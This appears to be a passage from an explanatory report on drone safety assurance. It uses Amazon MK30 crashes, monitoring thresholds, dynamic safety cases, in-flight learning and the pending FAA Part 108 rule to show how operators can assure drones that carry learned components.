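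Amazon's delivery drones have gone through all these kinds of change except, as far as public records show, a harmful retraining. On 16 December 2024, two of its MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other during tests at Pendleton, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed one drone's loss of power to an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

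*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, attributes the crashes to false readings from lidar, which measured the drones' height by timing reflected laser pulses. The readings caused the software to register a landing in mid-air and stop the propellers, at 217 feet on one drone and 183 feet on the other. The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal switches that closed on touching the ground, and two of its three sensors had to indicate a landing before it registered one. People familiar with the MK30 told Bloomberg that its designers had removed the switches. Amazon called the report misleading and rejected the suggestion that the old switches would have prevented the crashes.

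The two changes interact, whoever is right about these crashes. In an invented example, a drone has a lidar and two switches, and each falsely indicates a landing on one flight in 10,000, independently of the others. If two sensors must agree, the drone falsely detects a landing on about three flights in 100 million. With lidar alone, it does so on one in 10,000. If an update then makes false lidar readings 100 times more common, the rate rises to about two flights in a million with the switches and one in 100 without them. An engineer reviewing the update therefore needs to know which sensors are still on the aircraft.

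The trigger for the false readings is less clear. Bloomberg reported light rain, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The probable cause does not mention machine learning, and a conventional program can misread lidar data just as easily. The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025) attributes the incident to an "AI malfunction", but an AI system generated that description, and the investigators' finding does not support it.

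A test at Pendleton in February 2025 involved a task closer to those that learned components perform. Employees placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30. The MK30 detected the drone, descended and hit the cart, then made an unplanned climb and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the crash to a failure to keep clear of an obstacle. Amazon says that the MK30's perception system uses machine learning to identify obstacles and other aircraft, so a learned component was probably active. The NTSB did not establish whether a neural network failed to detect the cart or other software commanded the descent onto it.

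### A crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making commercial flights from Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane. The times below come from the NTSB narratives reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) and in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's base |
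| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone, on a route planned at about 200 feet, hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane, which is no longer working |

A battery fire broke out, but nobody was hurt. The crane's operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. The NTSB's factual report gives no probable cause and does not mention perception software. The MK30 carries a learned component, but no public finding establishes whether that component should have detected a crane during fast forward flight or whether it failed to.

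The operator's part of the safety argument plainly failed. Amazon plans routes around known obstacles, and its crews looked for new ones twice a day, in the morning and around midday. Cranes were a known hazard, since Amazon had used them in its own tests. The weak assumption was that a route found clear in the morning would stay clear until the next scan. With scans five hours apart, a crane that goes up at a random moment stands unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. At six flights an hour along the route, that exposes an average of 15 flights, which hourly scans would reduce to three.

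The second collision was easier to prevent. The first drone's data stopped while it was flying, seven minutes before the second drone left. A rule halting departures along a route whenever a drone disappears from it would have kept the second on the ground, whatever had happened to the first. FLYING reported that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, said two strikes on one obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate a "systemic problem". Amazon paused its flights there and planned to resume them two days after the accident, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

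### Warnings before an accident

Operational monitoring means collecting and reviewing data from aircraft in service so that people can restrict flights before an accident happens. For a learned component, the records need to include the model's version, its inputs and outputs, the commands that followed, the aircraft's position, the weather, and every use of a backup. Few drones can store all their video. If developers keep only images in which the network detected something, they will discard images of objects it missed, so they also need to keep a random sample of the rest.

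The operator can check the camera against traffic that broadcasts its position, comparing each broadcast with the camera's output to measure how far away the camera first detected the aircraft. This requires no staged encounters, but it leaves out gliders and other aircraft without transmitters, which the camera is most needed to detect.

The survey drone's operator might use indicators like these:

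| Indicator | What it may reveal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects broadcasting aircraft later than it used to | Drift, a dirty lens or a worse model version | Inspect the camera, then limit flights to conditions where it still works |
| Two height sensors disagree more often | Dust, a failing sensor or a faulty update | Ground the affected drones, or the fleet if all have the same update |
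| The backup takes over more often | New conditions or a change in the network's behaviour | Review the recordings within a day |
| A drone touches an obstacle, even without damage | A hazard that detection or route planning missed | Stop similar flights until someone finds the reason |
| A drone disappears in flight | Collision, power failure or loss of radio contact | Stop departures on that route immediately |

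The last two need no statistics, because a single event is enough to act on. For frequent events, the operator has to choose a threshold. Suppose the backup normally takes over five times in 100 flight hours and the fleet flies 100 hours a week. A threshold of ten takeovers a week would cause a false alarm about once in 31 weeks, and if the true rate doubled, the operator would have a just over 50% chance of noticing in the first week. Raising the threshold to 12 reduces false alarms to about one in three and a half years, but lowers the chance of noticing a doubling in the first week to 30%.

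The operator's staff can review alarms daily, while the developer looks for patterns across all operators and the authority examines serious events. At least one reviewer needs the power to stop flights without asking the people responsible for deliveries. Restarting flights should require more than a period without alarms, because a grounded fleet produces no new ones.

Amazon's handling of dust shows how useful monitoring can be. The company expected more dust around Phoenix, but learned from service data that it could sometimes disturb an altitude sensor. Amazon says this never caused a safety event in service. It paused the whole fleet in January 2025 and changed the system. The FAA approved a test plan for the software updates, including those to altitude sensing, on 12 March, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. Most of this is Amazon's own account, and the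 pause came only weeks after the Oregon crashes, although Amazon denied that they were the main reason for it.

Small events are easier to overlook. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery and landed safely. Amazon reported it and the FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB called it a "non-action event". On 20 November 2026, an MK30 in a Detroit suburb hit a fibre-optic cable, also while climbing away from a delivery, lost a propeller and came down on a roof, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Nobody was hurt in either case. Investigators have not published a cause for the later crash, so it is too early to conclude that lessons from Waco would have prevented it. The two events should still be counted together, even though one damaged only a cable and some propellers.

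### Safety cases tied to live data

Most safety cases are documents that people revise every few months or years. A dynamic safety case links its claims to data from service, so it changes as the data change. *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2019) proposes such a framework, in which machine learning also helps produce the evidence. Any model used this way needs its own assurance.

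This approach would suit the survey drone's goal G2, that its camera detects other aircraft at 1,200 metres in at least 80% of encounters. If the fleet logs 500 encounters in a month and detects the other aircraft at that distance in 430 of them, the rate is 86% and the claim holds. If it does so in only 380 of 500 the next month, the rate is 76%. A camera that still met the 80% figure would produce a result this low less than 2% of the time. The software would mark G2 and the top claim that depends on it as doubtful, and the operator could ground the drones that afternoon instead of waiting for an annual review.

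The objection to counting safe flights is that confidence can rise much faster than rare hazards appear. A fleet that makes 50 flights a day for 100 days completes 5,000 flights. If none hits a crane, the zero-failure rule appears to limit the chance of a strike to 6 in 10,000 per flight. But if a crane goes up unnoticed on the route on one day in 200, there is a 61% chance that none went up during those 100 days, in which case no flight tested the drone against one. When a crane does go up, every flight along the route is in danger until somebody notices it. The flights are therefore not independent tests, and counting them as if they were overstates the evidence that the fleet is safe.

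A correct estimate of the risk of fatal crashes would change slowly during operation. An assessor who starts with a 10% probability that the drones have a flaw causing a fatal crash every 100,000 hours on average should lower it only to 9.1% after 10,000 hours without such a crash. A display that turns green in that time is probably using plentiful data about ordinary detections to support a claim about rare accidents.

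This is a strong objection to raising confidence automatically, but not to lowering it. A sensible dynamic safety case would let live data suspend a claim at once, but require a person to approve any relaxation of limits. It would also count exposure to each hazard separately, for example by recording the number of new obstacles on a route as well as flights.

### Models that learn in flight

A frozen model gives engineers a fixed reference to compare with the live data. If the model also changes in service, a drop in performance could come from the surroundings, the aircraft or the latest update.

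Some adaptation is manageable. For example, a conventional controller might re-estimate the aircraft's weight during flight. This changes one number between known limits, so engineers can test the controller across that range. A neural network that adjusts thousands of parameters has no comparable range to test. Learning to detect gliders may also make the network worse at detecting helicopters, because it uses the same parameters for both.

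The drone also has no reliable source of correct labels in flight. If it mistakes a distant glider for a bird and trains on its own answer, it reinforces the mistake. Near collisions would provide a clearer training signal, but it would be too dangerous to let the drone have enough of them to learn from. Different drones would meet different traffic and learn to behave differently, so a safe month for one would be weak evidence about another. After a crash, investigators would need to recover the exact weights in use at that moment.

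Updating the drones overnight allows a test before each flight, but unacceptable versions can still pass it. Twenty drones learning separately and updating every night produce 7,300 versions a year. If one version in ten is unacceptable and the test catches 95% of those, about 37 unacceptable versions still fly each year. Developers get most of the benefit with less risk by collecting data from the whole fleet, retraining on the ground and releasing one frozen version after full tests. A model that adapts in flight would depend entirely on run-time assurance, which cannot easily detect other aircraft that a camera-based neural network misses.

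### What Part 108 would change

The FAA had not issued Part 108, its rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, by the legal deadline of 7 December 2026. The next morning, the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs was still reviewing the rule, which it had received on 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Part 108 therefore imposes no duties yet on avoiding traffic, reporting incidents or changing software. Operators meanwhile rely on individual permissions, such as the exemption that covered Amazon's flights in Arizona.

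Under the proposal, according to Ryan, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones unless they are arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. AOPA wants the FAA to keep the present rules, which depend on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. The FAA reopened comments on the question in January. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

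A duty to give way adds much less to a safety case than a working detector does. If 20% of the near collisions a drone would have without an avoidance system involve aircraft that do not broadcast, a system that prevents 95% of the others and none of these has a risk ratio of 0.24. If the new duty led pilots of the non-broadcasting aircraft to see and avoid the drone in a tenth of these encounters, the ratio would fall only to 0.22. A camera that prevented two-thirds of these near collisions would lower it to about 0.11. A developer who relies on the proposed right of way could also lose that premise if the final rule omits it.
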